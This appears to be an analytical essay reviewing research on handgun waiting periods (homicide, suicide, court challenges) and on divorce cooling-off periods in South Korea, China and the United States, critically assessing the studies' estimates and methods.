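RAND, an American research organisation, has reviewed this literature for a decade. The fifth edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy* (RAND, 2026), came out in January 2026 and covers 207 studies and 18 types of policy. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), the review found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce total homicides but only limited evidence that they reduce gun homicides.

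The Trace (2020) explained that "moderate" in the 2020 edition meant that at least two studies supported a conclusion and none contradicted it. The grade therefore describes confidence that an effect exists, not how large it is. The evidence is stronger for all homicides than for gun homicides, which is odd because a handgun wait can hardly prevent stabbings. The most likely reason is that different studies measured different outcomes. Daniel Webster, who directed a gun policy centre at Johns Hopkins University, praised the review in 2020 but objected that it grouped together laws that might have different effects. Studies of waits have the same problem, since several count a permit system as a wait.

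On this evidence, waiting periods probably prevent some homicides, but the reduction is more likely to be a few percent than 17%, and it could be zero.

### People who need a gun quickly

A waiting period also delays a handgun purchase by a woman whose former partner has just threatened to kill her. Kopel, an attorney who opposed a federal wait, accepted that it would save at least one life somewhere. But he argued that it would disarm law-abiding people and divert police from other work, which might make the country as a whole less safe.

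There is little direct evidence on how often people are killed while waiting for a gun. Napoletano reports that RAND's review found major gaps in research on defensive gun use. But homicide statistics include these deaths. If they were common, homicides would rise after a state adopted a waiting period, and none of the studies above found a significant rise. A small number of such deaths could still go undetected in the total.

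Homicide counts also miss rapes and assaults that a gun might have prevented. Ludwig and Cook describe an earlier study by the economist John Lott, which found that rape rose 3.9% and aggravated assault 3.7% in the Brady states relative to the others. Both increases were statistically significant, but the study had only ten months of data after the law took effect. A wait may also delay a gun purchase by a threatened woman's partner as well as her own, and Koenig and Schindler's results on domestic killings suggest the opposite of Lott's.

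### Waiting periods in court

Two of the newest waiting periods soon faced constitutional challenges. A federal judge blocked Maine's 72-hour wait in February 2025, and the state appealed. New Mexico's law required a seven-day wait for almost all gun purchases, even if the buyer had already passed a background check. Judge James Browning at first let the state enforce it, according to ABC News' *Federal court won't block New Mexico's 7-day waiting period on gun purchases*.

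The Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025, holding that the wait probably violates the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Tenth Circuit Strikes Down New Mexico's Seven-Day Firearm Waiting Period* (2025). Under the Supreme Court's current test, judges ask whether the amendment's text covers the conduct and whether the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation, so estimates of lives saved matter little. Defenders of the law argued that a short delay in a sale does not meaningfully restrict the right to have a gun, News From The States reported.

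The case went back to Browning, who applied the appeals ruling narrowly. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Ortega Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the state from enforcing the wait against the two plaintiffs, Samuel Ortega and Rebecca Scott. The order describes the appeals ruling as covering people who have passed a background check. The appeals ruling therefore threatens cooling-off periods more than delays that last only as long as a background check takes.

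Browning's final judgment in August 2026 also granted relief only to Ortega and Scott, although NRA-ILA's *District Court Enters Final Judgment Striking Down New Mexico's Waiting Period Law* (2026) presented it as ending the law. According to NRA-ILA, New Mexico's attorney general agreed in November 2026 to a preliminary injunction in an NRA challenge to the seven-day wait.

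## Do handgun waiting periods reduce suicide?

More than half of American gun deaths are suicides. In 2024 the national suicide rate was 13.7 per 100,000 people, including 7.9 by gun, according to Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*. In a population of about 340 million, that is roughly 27,000 gun suicides a year.

Suicide is also the harm that best fits the idea that a dangerous state of mind is temporary. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) cites research showing that periods of intense suicidal thinking last only a few hours on average. Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, reports on its web page *Waiting Periods* that most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. It also reports that people use guns in fewer than 6% of attempts, although guns account for more than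 half of suicide deaths.

A delay can therefore prevent suicides without curing anyone's depression. If it keeps a gun out of reach for a few bad days, many people will survive them, and most of those people will not die by suicide later. But the average of a few hours is for suicidal thinking in general, and people who go as far as buying a gun may be in a longer crisis. A crisis can also return after the wait ends.

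### Who a wait can reach

A waiting period doesn't delay access to a gun for someone who already has one at home. In the states that Donohue and colleagues studied, about 37% of households had a gun. RAND links 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states to household gun ownership, more than to any other factor it examined. But Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher suicide rates than other states with similar gun ownership.

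If waiting periods reduce suicide by delaying access to guns, they should have a smaller effect where more people already own guns, and Donohue and colleagues found this pattern. Their estimates imply that a purchase delay reduces gun suicides among young adults by about 9% where 30% of households have a gun and by about 7% where 45% do.

The most detailed evidence on individual buyers comes from a project that tracked handgun ownership and deaths among about 29 million adults in California from 2004 to 2016. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, report that men who became handgun owners died by gun suicide at about 8 times the rate of other men, and women who became owners at about 35 times the rate of other women. Some of these people bought a gun because they were already suicidal, so the gun did not cause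 the whole difference. But women who had not bought a handgun themselves also had about a 50% higher risk of suicide if they lived with someone who had.

Studdert and colleagues, who compared the Californian owners with non-owners, found that the risk of gun suicide was highest immediately after the first purchase, but that 52% of the gun suicides among new owners happened more than a year later. California makes buyers wait ten days, so even the early deaths came after a wait. Some buyers were evidently still suicidal after ten days or became suicidal again soon afterwards.

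These figures imply that a wait of a few days can prevent only a limited number of suicides through cooling off alone. Cooling off can save only people who have no gun, try to buy one during a crisis and recover before they can collect it. The wait may also prevent some later deaths if people give up on buying a gun altogether, as some would-be buyers seem to have done during the rush to buy guns in 2012–13.

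### How large is the fall?

Luca and colleagues linked waiting periods to 17% fewer gun homicides and 7–11% fewer gun suicides, but the suicide result did not hold up when they allowed each state its own long-run trend. Edwards and colleagues estimated a 2–7% fall in gun suicides. According to Medical Xpress (2018), they calculated that introducing purchase delays in the 32 states without them would save about 600 lives a year.

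Both studies relied on the older kind of regression, with its forbidden comparisons. Donohue and colleagues tested how much these comparisons affect the results. For each change in the law, they built a separate dataset of the counties it affected and counties where the law stayed the same, then combined the datasets. This method showed a 3.3% fall in gun suicides among adults, with a 95% range of about 1% to 6%, compared with a 7.0% fall under the older regression. Earlier estimates may therefore be about twice as high as they should be.

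Arnold and Priestley (2025) also used county data and adjusted for other state gun laws. They found that gun suicides fell by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026).

Two papers from 2026 give much larger figures. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used six decades of county records to estimate a 12% fall in gun suicides. Goh and colleagues found 13% fewer gun suicides in states with waiting periods, but Psychiatric News notes that their study was cross-sectional and could not establish cause. Purtle and colleagues warn against cross-sectional studies of gun laws because states with strict laws also tend to have fewer guns, so their suicide rates might be low even without the laws.

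De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel (2026), in *State Gun Laws and County-Level Firearm-Related Suicide Rates*, tested eight kinds of gun law in 637 counties from 2000 to 2023. They linked five of them, but not waiting periods, to lower gun suicide rates. Few states changed their waiting periods in those years, so the study had little chance of detecting a small effect. They linked handgun permits to a 6.7% fall. Luca, Edwards and Donohue all count the time needed to get a permit as a delay, but an applicant usually also has to deal with an official and pass a check, so part of the effect in those three studies may not come from waiting.

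| Study | Years | Delays counted | Change in gun suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | Waits and permits | −7% to −11% |
| Edwards and colleagues | 1990–2013 | Waits and permits | −2% to −7% |
| Donohue and colleagues, all adults | 1987–2019 | Waits and permits | −3.3% |
| Donohue and colleagues, ages 21–34 | 1987–2019 | Waits and permits | −6.1% |
| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | Waits | about −5% |
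| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | Waits | −12% |
| Goh and colleagues | 1981–2024 | Waits | −13% |
| De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel | 2000–2023 | Waits | No clear link |

The most believable estimate is a 3–5% fall in gun suicides, because it comes from the studies with more careful comparisons and is small enough to be consistent with the limited number of people a wait can affect. If no state had a wait and every state adopted one, a fall of that size would mean about 800 to 1,350 fewer gun suicides a year, out of 27,000. The real gain would be smaller because some states already have waits.

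Purtle and colleagues report that in 2023 RAND rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides as moderate, based on two studies that met its standards. When RAND released its 2026 edition, it announced more confidence that permit laws reduce homicide and did not mention waiting periods.

### Young adults or people over 55?

Donohue and colleagues found that purchase delays reduce gun suicides mainly among young adults. Gun suicides fell by 6.1% among people aged 21–34, compared with 2.7% at ages 35–54 and 2.4% at 55 and over. The last two figures could be due to chance. When they estimated the effect separately for each year of age, the fall was about 9% for the youngest adults and shrank to zero by around age 75.

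They also compared gun suicides with drink-driving arrests to check whether risky behaviour in general was changing in these counties. Relative to those arrests, gun suicides among young adults fell by about 10%, while the effect for older people was again small and uncertain.

They attribute this to young people's suicides being more often impulsive. But they define an impulsive suicide as one that a delay in getting the gun could prevent, so the explanation partly restates the result. Older people might instead benefit less from a wait because they are more likely to already have a gun. Donohue and colleagues reply that household gun ownership hardly differed between young and elderly adults in the 1980s and 1990s. When they adjusted for ownership, the effect was still smaller in the older groups, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

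The gap between the age groups is also less certain than it looks, although Donohue and colleagues report that it is statistically significant. If the estimates for the youngest and oldest groups are independent, the published standard errors imply that the difference between them is only about 1.4 times its own standard error, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

*Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* (Bhatt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) linked the repeal of Missouri's handgun permit law to a 21.8% rise in gun suicides at ages 19–24. This is limited evidence about waiting periods, because it concerns a permit law in a single state. When Missouri later lowered the minimum age for carrying a concealed gun, suicides without a gun also rose by 29.7% among 14- to 18-year-olds, so something other than gun laws was probably affecting young people there.

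Hadah and colleagues report the opposite age pattern, with a 40% fall in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over. They also report a 37% fall among white people. Their own figures make both results very hard to believe.

| Group | Estimated fall per 100,000 people | Average gun suicide rate in adopting counties |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.92 | 7.6 |
| Men | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Aged 55 and over | 25 | 18.6 |
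| White people | 14.4 | 12.6 |

For older people, the estimated fall of 25 is larger than the average rate of 18.6. If that fall were a 40% reduction, the rate would have been 62.5 before the law and 37.5 after it, so the average over the whole period could not be 18.6. A starting rate of 62.5 would also be about four times Wyoming's overall gun suicide rate of 15.1, the highest of any state in 2024.

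The results for the groups also don't fit the result for the whole population. If people over 55 make up a fifth of residents, a fall of 25 in their rate lowers the overall rate by 5 even if nobody else benefits, but Hadah and colleagues found an overall fall of only 0.92. The figure for white people, who are most of the population, is even harder to reconcile with the overall result.

Small counties are a likely cause, because the method gives every county the same weight. In a county with 200 residents over 55, one death produces a rate of 500 per 100,000, and the next year the rate may be zero. The rates for older people in the data average 25, with a standard deviation of 221. Donohue and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using only the largest quarter of counties and taking population into account.

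Hadah and colleagues warn that the estimates for these two groups are imprecise, but the abstract omits this warning when it presents the result for older people, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Hadah and colleagues also accept that a wait should have less effect on white people, because they are more likely to own a gun already.

An older study by Ludwig and Cook offers some support for an effect on older people. They compared states before and after the Brady Act and found a clear fall in gun suicides only at ages 55 and over. The fall was 0.92 per 100,000, less than a twentieth of the figure from Hadah and colleagues. Waiting periods may have a modest effect among both the youngest and oldest adults, but the evidence for focusing on either group is weak.

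### A gun law that seemed to prevent other suicides

The 12% figure for the whole population does not have the same arithmetical problem, but there are other reasons to doubt it. After states adopted waiting periods, suicides without a gun also fell among men, older people and white people. A handgun waiting period should leave the number of these suicides unchanged, or raise it if some people switch methods.

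Hadah and colleagues suggest that the laws may have made people more aware of suicide, or that some people who planned to use another method tried to buy a gun first. They also consider the simpler explanation that the same states improved mental health services or passed other protective laws at the time. Their model does not adjust for other laws or for economic conditions, so its estimate of the waiting period's effect would include the effects of any such changes.

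The results for states that repealed their waits point to the same problem. After repeal, gun suicides rose by 4.5% and suicides without a gun rose by 12.6%, so guns accounted for a smaller share of all suicides. Among people over 55, gun suicides fell by 5.1% while other suicides rose by 15.5%, the opposite of the expected effect of easier access to guns.

The overall result also depends on the statistical method. In an earlier version of the paper (2021, revised in 2025), Hadah and Compta analysed nearly the same data with a different modern estimator. They found a fall of about 0.5 per 100,000, or 7%, which was not statistically significant.

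Hadah and colleagues also calculate that waits prevent about 3,000 deaths a year. A fall of 0.92 per 100,000 would prevent that many only if it applied to the whole US population of about 330 million. Most Americans live in states without a wait, so 3,000 is at best the number of deaths a national wait would prevent each year.

### Wisconsin repeals its 48-hour wait

Wisconsin repealed its handgun waiting period in 2015. Powell adapted the synthetic control method to study the repeal and estimates that handgun suicides rose by about 30% over the following four years (p = 0.046).

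A 30% rise means about 23% of the handgun suicides after the repeal would not have happened under the old law. If the wait had worked only by letting crises pass, all of those people would have had to use a handgun bought in the previous two days or so. This is hard to believe because many people already own guns, and about half of the gun suicides among new owners in California came more than a year after the purchase.

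The final estimate combines the comparison for Wisconsin with those for states whose comparison groups include Wisconsin. The last column below shows how much each comparison contributes to the final estimate, calculated as its own estimate multiplied by its weight.

| State imitated | Weight | Estimated rise per 100,000 | Share of the final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 9.9% | 0.232 | 22% |
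| Iowa | 35.7% | 0.038 | 13% |
| Indiana | 34.5% | 0.063 | 21% |
| Mississippi | 19.4% | 0.232 | 43% |

California and Rhode Island make up the small remainder. Wisconsin's comparison has little weight because no mix of the other states matches it well. The estimates also vary widely. On its own, Iowa's comparison would imply a rise of about 11%, while Wisconsin's and Mississippi's would each imply about 66%.

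The list of states also contains a discrepancy. Powell names eight states that kept their waiting periods and could serve as comparisons: California, Hawaii, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Minnesota, New Jersey and Rhode Island. Indiana and Mississippi are not among them, yet they supply more than half of the weight and almost two thirds of the estimated rise. Someone may have mislabelled two columns, since Indiana comes right after Illinois in alphabetical order and Mississippi right after Minnesota. If so, the result stands, but if the calculation did include Indiana and Mississippi, it did not make the comparison that Powell describes.

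Powell counted only deaths recorded as handgun suicides. Some of the rise could come from people who would otherwise have used another type of gun, or from officials recording the type of gun more often.

Oliphant (2022) studied the same repeal with the same eight comparison states and also found a rise in suicide, as Hadah and colleagues report. Oliphant used a version of synthetic control that first removes lasting differences in level between states. When Powell tried this version, Wisconsin's rate was already rising relative to the synthetic control before the repeal, so part of the later rise may have other causes.

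Dunton and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method, tracking Wisconsin's suicide rate over time. With data from only one state, it is hard to separate the effect of the repeal from other influences, and Purtle and colleagues note that the national suicide rate has risen by 37% since 2000. The Wisconsin studies support the view that ending a waiting period can increase suicide deaths, but they don't establish by how many.

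### Other methods and other states

Edwards and colleagues found no evidence that people switched to other suicide methods. Donohue and colleagues found that purchase delays had no effect on non-gun suicides and concluded that total suicides fell.

Arnold and Priestley estimated that waiting periods cut gun suicides by 5% and all suicides by about 2%. Guns account for about 58% of suicides, so if nobody switched to another method, a 5% fall in gun suicides would lower the total by about 2.9%. The smaller fall they found might mean that up to a third of the people whom the wait kept from using a gun died in another way, but rounding and chance could also explain it.

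In the study by Hadah and colleagues, suicides without a gun rose by 0.6% overall after states adopted waiting periods, which would offset only a small part of the fall in gun suicides. But the unexplained falls among men, older people and white people make it hard to learn anything about substitution from this study. Powell's estimate covers only handgun suicides, not other methods.

Ludwig and Cook found no clear fall in total suicides after the Brady Act, even though gun suicides fell among older people. RAND's 2023 review rated the evidence on total suicides as limited, one grade below its rating for gun suicides. This is partly because a small effect on gun suicides is hard to detect in the total. For example, a 3% fall in gun suicides lowers all suicides by less than 2%.

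Research on physical barriers at places where many suicides occur gives an example of partial substitution. Purtle and colleagues describe a review in which barriers cut deaths at those places by 86%. Deaths at nearby sites rose by 44% as some people went elsewhere, but the total in the cities studied still fell by 28%.

People may also get around a wait by obtaining a gun in another state. Arnold and Priestley found that waits reduced suicides in counties more than 50 miles from a state without a wait, but found no statistically significant reduction in closer counties. They conclude that a national or regional wait would save more lives than the same rule in scattered states.

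The pattern suggests that waits work by restricting access to guns, since a general improvement in mental health would not stop 50 miles from the border. But federal law bars dealers from handing a handgun directly to a resident of another state, so if purchases across the border explain the result, many of them must be private or illegal sales. Border counties may also differ in other ways, such as having more guns in circulation. The border finding also means that studies of whole states average places where a wait has an effect with places where it has little.

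### How long should the wait be?

State handgun waits have ranged from 2 to 15 days, but most studies treat them alike. Hadah and colleagues estimated that each extra day lowered gun suicides by 0.74%. By that estimate, lengthening a wait from three days to ten would prevent about 5% of gun suicides. Hadah and colleagues call the result suggestive. It is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and it comes from the older kind of regression.

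Their estimates for older people and white people are again impossible to take literally. Each extra day of waiting supposedly cuts gun suicides by 22.5% among people over 55 and 25.6% among white people. At that rate, a five-day wait would eliminate gun suicide in both groups.

The length of suicidal crises is a better, though rough, guide to how long a wait should be. If most crises last for hours, even a two-day wait should outlast them, and the first days of a wait should prevent more suicides than later ones. But the deaths soon after purchase in California show that ten days are not enough for everyone. No study has compared otherwise similar places with short and long waits, so the evidence gives little reason to choose seven days over three.

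What happens during the wait may matter as much as its length. A waiting period does not by itself put a buyer in touch with anyone, so a person in despair can spend all three days alone. Purtle and colleagues report some evidence that crisis lines prevent suicide. In the United States, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline takes calls and texts at any hour, and a state could require dealers to give every buyer the number when the wait begins.

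## Do divorce cooling-off periods prevent hasty divorces?

A hasty divorce is easier to undo than a shooting because the couple can marry each other again, but both have to want to, and by then they may have sold the house and moved the children to new schools. Many governments therefore require a wait, usually called a cooling-off period in divorce law, between filing for divorce and getting it.

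Divorce records are also unusually useful for studying how waiting periods work, because they can show both how many couples file and how many complete the divorce. Studies of handgun waiting periods mostly count sales or deaths.

### South Korea's courts adopt a wait one by one

In the early 2000s, South Korean couples who agreed to divorce could be divorced within hours of filing, or by the next day at the latest. Divorces had risen from 1.5 per 1,000 people in 1995 to 3.5 in 2003, which worried judges and politicians. For *Projection Bias in Divorce*, Lee (2010) used freedom-of-information requests and telephone interviews to collect most of the dates on which the country's 54 courts and branch courts introduced a waiting period.

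A branch court in Jecheon introduced a two-week wait in March 2004. Seoul Family Court, the largest court for divorce, followed with a one-week wait in March 2005 and extended it to three weeks a year later. By May 2008, 46 of the 54 courts had a wait, most often three weeks. On 22 June 2008, a national law set the period at three months for couples with minor children and one month for everyone else. Judges could shorten or waive it in urgent cases, including domestic violence.

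Many courts also shortened the wait for couples who saw a counsellor. In Pohang, for example, the wait was three months but was waived for couples who had counselling, so the rule there was mainly a strong incentive to get it.

### Three explanations for a fall in divorces

Lee set out three reasons why a wait might reduce divorces, each with its own predictions.

Couples can foresee that a waiting period will be a nuisance, so some will not bother to file, and others will file early to escape the rule. During the wait, a couple may also learn something they could not foresee, such as that counselling helps or that living apart is lonely. This does not change how often couples file, but it leads some to drop out afterwards.

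The last is projection bias, in which a furious couple file because they expect to stay furious. Knowing they will have to wait three weeks does not change this expectation, so filings stay the same. Some couples then calm down and stay married.

| Explanation | Filings just before the rule | Filings after it | Completed divorces after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rise | Fall | Fall |
| New information | No change | No change | Fall |
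| Projection bias | No change | No change | Fall |

The test can therefore distinguish the burden of the wait from the other two explanations, new information and projection bias, but not those two from each other. Even the first distinction is imperfect, since some couples may learn about the wait only when they reach the courthouse and give up after filing.

### Filings held up while divorces fell

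Lee compared monthly filings and divorces in the 54 court districts from 2003 to 2008. In the lowest of the main estimates, a waiting period reduced completed divorces by 4.7% and did not change filings. Lee concluded from this that about one divorce in twenty was impulsive.

A second calculation tracks the effect over time. The table converts its estimates into percentages of the average monthly rates.

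| Period | Filings | Completed divorces |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before the wait | +3.8% | +0.6% |
| Month of adoption | +1.0% | −10.9% |
| Next six months | −1.0% | −4.2% |
| After that | −1.7% | −2.8% |

The three falls in completed divorces are statistically significant, but none of the changes in filings after adoption are. The rise in filings before adoption is only marginally significant, but it fits the explanation that couples see the wait as a burden, since those who thought it trivial had no reason to file early.

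Completed divorces did not clearly rise in those two months, which is odd because a couple could still divorce within a day. Lee suspects a mismatch in the data, since filings are sorted by court and divorces by the husband's address. Couples could file where they lived or where either spouse had a registered legal domicile, so some had up to six courts to choose from. A couple could avoid the wait by filing in a district without one. Filings did not clearly drop at the courts with a wait, as they would have if many couples had done this.

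The fall in completed divorces shrank from 11% to 2.8% over the long run. Part of the drop in the first month was only postponement, because some couples who filed that month had to finish in the next. The long-run figures are more informative, and they show a weaker contrast between filings and divorces than the headline result, with filings down 1.7%. The 95% range for filings runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 2%, so couples who never filed could account for much of the lasting fall in divorces.

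The fading may also make the 4.7% estimate too high. That estimate comes from the older kind of regression, which partly compares courts that adopted a wait later with courts that already had one. If divorces were rising again at the early courts, the fall at the later courts would look larger than it was.

### The 20% fall under the national rule

Lee also estimated that the longer national wait reduced divorces by about 20%. This figure is much less reliable because the data end in December 2008, only six months after the rule began. A couple with children who filed in October could not finish until January, so the data would not include their divorce.

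Lee found that completed divorces fell by about 21% at the eight courts that had no wait before the national rule, but postponement alone could produce a fall of that size. Suppose 100 couples file at such a court each month from July to December, and half of them have children. If childless couples must wait one month and couples with children three, 250 of the 300 childless couples can finish by the end of December, but only 150 of the 300 couples with children. Completed divorces over those six months would fall by a third, even if every couple eventually divorced.

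The same problem affects the apparent benefit of longer waits. Waits of less than three weeks had no clear effect on divorces, while three-week waits reduced them by about 4% and longer waits by about 21%. But most of the data on longer waits come from those last six months. Filings also fell by about 3% under the longer waits, a marginally significant drop that suggests a wait of months may deter some couples from filing.

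### More effect in August than in January

To separate projection bias from new information, Lee estimated the effect for each calendar month. It was largest in August, followed by September, and was not significant from November to March. August is the most uncomfortable month in South Korea, and the effect was strongest when heat and humidity were high. Lee argues that couples learn about as much during a winter wait as a summer one, but that heat makes people more emotional. If so, a larger effect in summer would suggest impulsive filings.

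This evidence is weak. Lee planned the monthly analysis as a robustness check and only later used it to choose between the explanations. The effect is significant in August and not in January, but the published standard errors imply that the difference between the two months is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The start of the national rule may also have contributed to the difference, because couples with children who filed after 22 June 2008 generally couldn't finish until late September. That would have made divorces unusually rare that summer regardless of the weather.

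The published article, *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013), also reports that divorces fell significantly after courts adopted a waiting period, but filings did not. The 4.7% and 20% figures come from the 2010 draft.

### Couples who had already separated

Wie and Kim (2015), in *Between Calm and Passion*, used difference-in-differences to study the same Korean reform and found a larger effect, with a lasting fall of about 9% in completed divorces. Filings did not change, but more couples withdrew them during the wait.

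The wait had no effect on couples who had already lived apart or who had what Wie and Kim call conclusive causes to divorce. This counts against inconvenience as the main explanation, since separated couples would find the process at least as inconvenient as couples who live together. Wie and Kim conclude that the couples who changed their minds had filed in an emotional state. The result is consistent with that explanation, but also with couples learning during the wait what separation would be like. A couple who have lived apart for a year would have little left to learn in three weeks.

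The Korean evidence therefore supports a modest effect, with the waiting period preventing probably between 3% and 9% of divorces. It shows fairly well that some couples file and then change their minds. It is still unclear whether they calmed down, learned something or listened to a counsellor. Even if the rule prevents 9% of divorces, about ten couples wait and then divorce anyway for each couple who stay married because of it, and at 4.7% about twenty do.

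### China adds a veto and a second trip

China introduced a 30-day wait on 1 January 2021 for couples who agree to divorce. Chambers' *Family Law 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a procedure in two stages. For 30 days after the couple apply, either spouse alone can withdraw the application. Within the next 30 days, both must appear together at the registration office to ask for the divorce certificate. If they don't, the application lapses.

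Either spouse can stop a divorce that both have agreed to by withdrawing or by missing the appointment. A husband who has second thoughts about the property settlement, for example, can stay at home that day. If the couple takes no further step before the period expires, the marriage continues. The rule also requires two trips, as some abortion laws do.

Fewer divorces under this rule could mean that more couples reconciled, more spouses blocked the divorce, or more couples missed an appointment. Zhang Yan, a family lawyer in Shenyang quoted in Sixth Tone's *‘Cool-Off Period’ Greatly Lowered Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021), mentioned both reconciliation and missed appointments. Appointments can also be scarce. A woman interviewed for *Gendered reacculturation and marriage negotiation among single Chinese female returnees* complained that her city offered very few divorce appointments but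 unlimited marriage appointments.

### A 72% fall in one quarter

Sixth Tone reported that 296,000 couples divorced in the first quarter of 2021, just after the rule took effect, 72% fewer than in the previous quarter. Many couples in big cities had rushed to divorce in late December, before the rule began. That rush raised the previous quarter's total, but it explains little of the drop, because the figure was also 71% lower than in the first quarter of 2019.

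The timing of the rule explains much more of the drop. Nobody who applied in January could get a certificate before the end of the month. If couples applied at a steady rate and took between 30 and 60 days to finish, divorces in that first quarter would have fallen by between one third and two thirds even if nobody had changed their mind.

The yearly figures are more informative. Registered divorces are those by agreement. The figures for 2019 to 2023 come from Zheng, Niu and Chen (2024), *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces*, and the 2024 figure comes from Cheng (2025), *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024*. Courts grant other divorces, usually when the spouses disagree about whether to part, who gets the children or how to divide the property. South China Morning Post's *China ends 9-year decline in new marriages in 2023* gives the court figure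 for 2022, and Eastmoney's *上半年婚姻数据出炉 “离结比”继续走高* (2026) gives the figure for 2024.

| Year | Registered divorces (millions) | Court divorces (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.05 | about 0.7 | about 4.7 |
| 2020 | 3.74 | – | – |
| 2021 | 2.14 | about 0.70 | about 2.84 |
| 2022 | 2.10 | 0.78 | 2.88 |
| 2023 | 2.59 | – | – |
| 2024 | 2.62 | 0.89 | 3.51 |

The 2019 court figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the 4.05 million registered divorces from a total of about 4.7 million (3.36 divorces per 1,000 people in a population of about 1.41 billion). The 2021 court figure comes from a similar subtraction, using the South China Morning Post's statement that total divorces rose by 1.4% in 2022. The 2024 total is from Lokmat Times' *China's tally of marriage registrations down in 2024* (2025).

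In the last three quarters of 2021, registered divorces averaged about 615,000 a quarter, 39% below the 2019 average. This is still a large fall, though smaller than 72%. Dong (2023), as described by Zheng and colleagues, similarly found that registered divorces in 2021 were 33–42% lower than in the previous three years.

Registered divorces in China then rose by 23% in 2023 and have kept rising, reversing some of the earlier fall. Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026) reports 1.274 million in the first half of 2024, 1.331 million in the same period of 2025 and 1.383 million in that of 2026. Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026) reports 2.08 million divorces for January to September 2026, a pace of almost 2.8 million a year. Eastmoney noted in August 2026 that the number of divorces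 granted by courts in 2025 had not yet been published.

The pandemic probably explains part of both the fall and the rebound. China kept strict controls until December 2022, which could have stopped couples from reaching a registration office. Marriages also fell, to 6.84 million in 2022, and then rose to 7.68 million in 2023, an increase that the divorce rule is unlikely to explain.

Marriages also fell from 13.47 million in 2013 to 6.1 million in 2024, so divorces should eventually fall even without a waiting period. Total divorces in 2024 were still about a quarter lower than in 2019. The rule may be responsible for a good part of that drop, but the yearly totals can't show how much.

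### Why 2.6 million is not a credible estimate

Zheng and colleagues estimate that the rule prevents about 2.6 million registered divorces a year and call its role decisive. But registered divorces fell by only 1.95 million between their peak in 2019 and their low in 2022. If the rule had prevented 2.6 million in 2022, there would have been 4.7 million registered divorces without it, far more than in any earlier year.

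The estimate comes from a regression on seven yearly national totals, from 2017 to 2023. The model includes a constant and six variables (the rule, national income, inflation, population, urbanisation and household income), so it has seven unknown numbers to estimate from seven observations. Such a model can fit the data perfectly whatever the true relationship is, just as a straight line can always pass through two points. No data are left over to estimate the uncertainty, so the reported statistical significance has no meaning.

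Zheng and colleagues accept that seven observations may be too few, so they repeat the analysis with data from 31 provinces. They estimate that the rule reduces registered divorces by 43,530 per province, or about 1.35 million in total, roughly half the national estimate. They then run a separate regression for each province, and the 31 results add up to 2.63 million. They take this as confirmation of the national estimate, but it is weak evidence because each regression again has only seven observations and the provincial divorces add up to the national total anyway.

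The main problem is that the rule began in every province on the same day, so there is no place without it to serve as a comparison. More data of this kind wouldn't solve that. The estimated effect includes the effects of whatever else changed after 2020, including the pandemic. Zheng and colleagues also treat half of 2020 as covered by the rule, although it had not yet started.

Zhang and Zhang, in *The divorce cooling-off period in China*, credit the national rule with curbing rash divorces. They also report that some regions tried a divorce waiting period before 2021. Comparing those regions with their neighbours might give a more believable estimate of the effect of a waiting period. But Zhang (2026), in *Cooling-Off Period Before Divorce in China*, still noted a lack of controlled studies five years after the national rule began.

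### Did contested divorces double?

Couples who can't complete a divorce by agreement may end up in court instead, and critics of the rule often cite a very large shift of this kind. China Digital Times, a site that follows Chinese media and censorship, translated a 2025 article from the legal blog Legal Circles that says contested divorces have risen by 101% while divorces by agreement have fallen by 14.16%. The article doesn't give a source for either figure or state which years it compares.

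According to official figures, courts granted about 0.7 million divorces in 2019 and 0.89 million in 2024, an increase of around 30% rather than a doubling. Registered divorces fell by 1.43 million over the same period. Even if the rule caused all the additional court divorces, they would offset about one seventh of that fall.

The number of lawsuits could have risen faster than the number of divorces that courts grant, because Chinese judges usually reject a first petition. China Justice Observer's *Why Chinese Courts Tend to Dismiss First-Time Divorce Applications?* (2021) explains that the spouse who sued must then wait six months before suing again, unless there are new facts. Judges have reason to dismiss, since dismissal takes less time than deciding custody and property and exposes them to less anger from the losing side.

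As a result, people who fail to complete the official wait face a second, unofficial one. If a woman's husband withdraws their joint application on day 29, she has to sue, will probably lose, and must wait another six months before suing again, so the 30-day rule ends up delaying her divorce by most of a year. This may be one reason why the court figures have not risen more.

### Living apart first in the United States

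Some American states make couples live apart for a set time before they can get a no-fault divorce, in which neither spouse has to prove that the other did wrong. This rule is more demanding than a wait after filing, because a couple who would rather share a home until the divorce must pay for two.

In *How "Cooling Off" Periods Endanger The Vulnerable*, Mostow (2025) examined these laws in all 50 states. She found no correlation between separation periods and lower divorce rates, and no measurable increase in reconciliation. The rules may even discourage couples from trying again, since moving back in together can restart the separation period. Mostow recommends that other states follow Maryland, which repealed its requirement.

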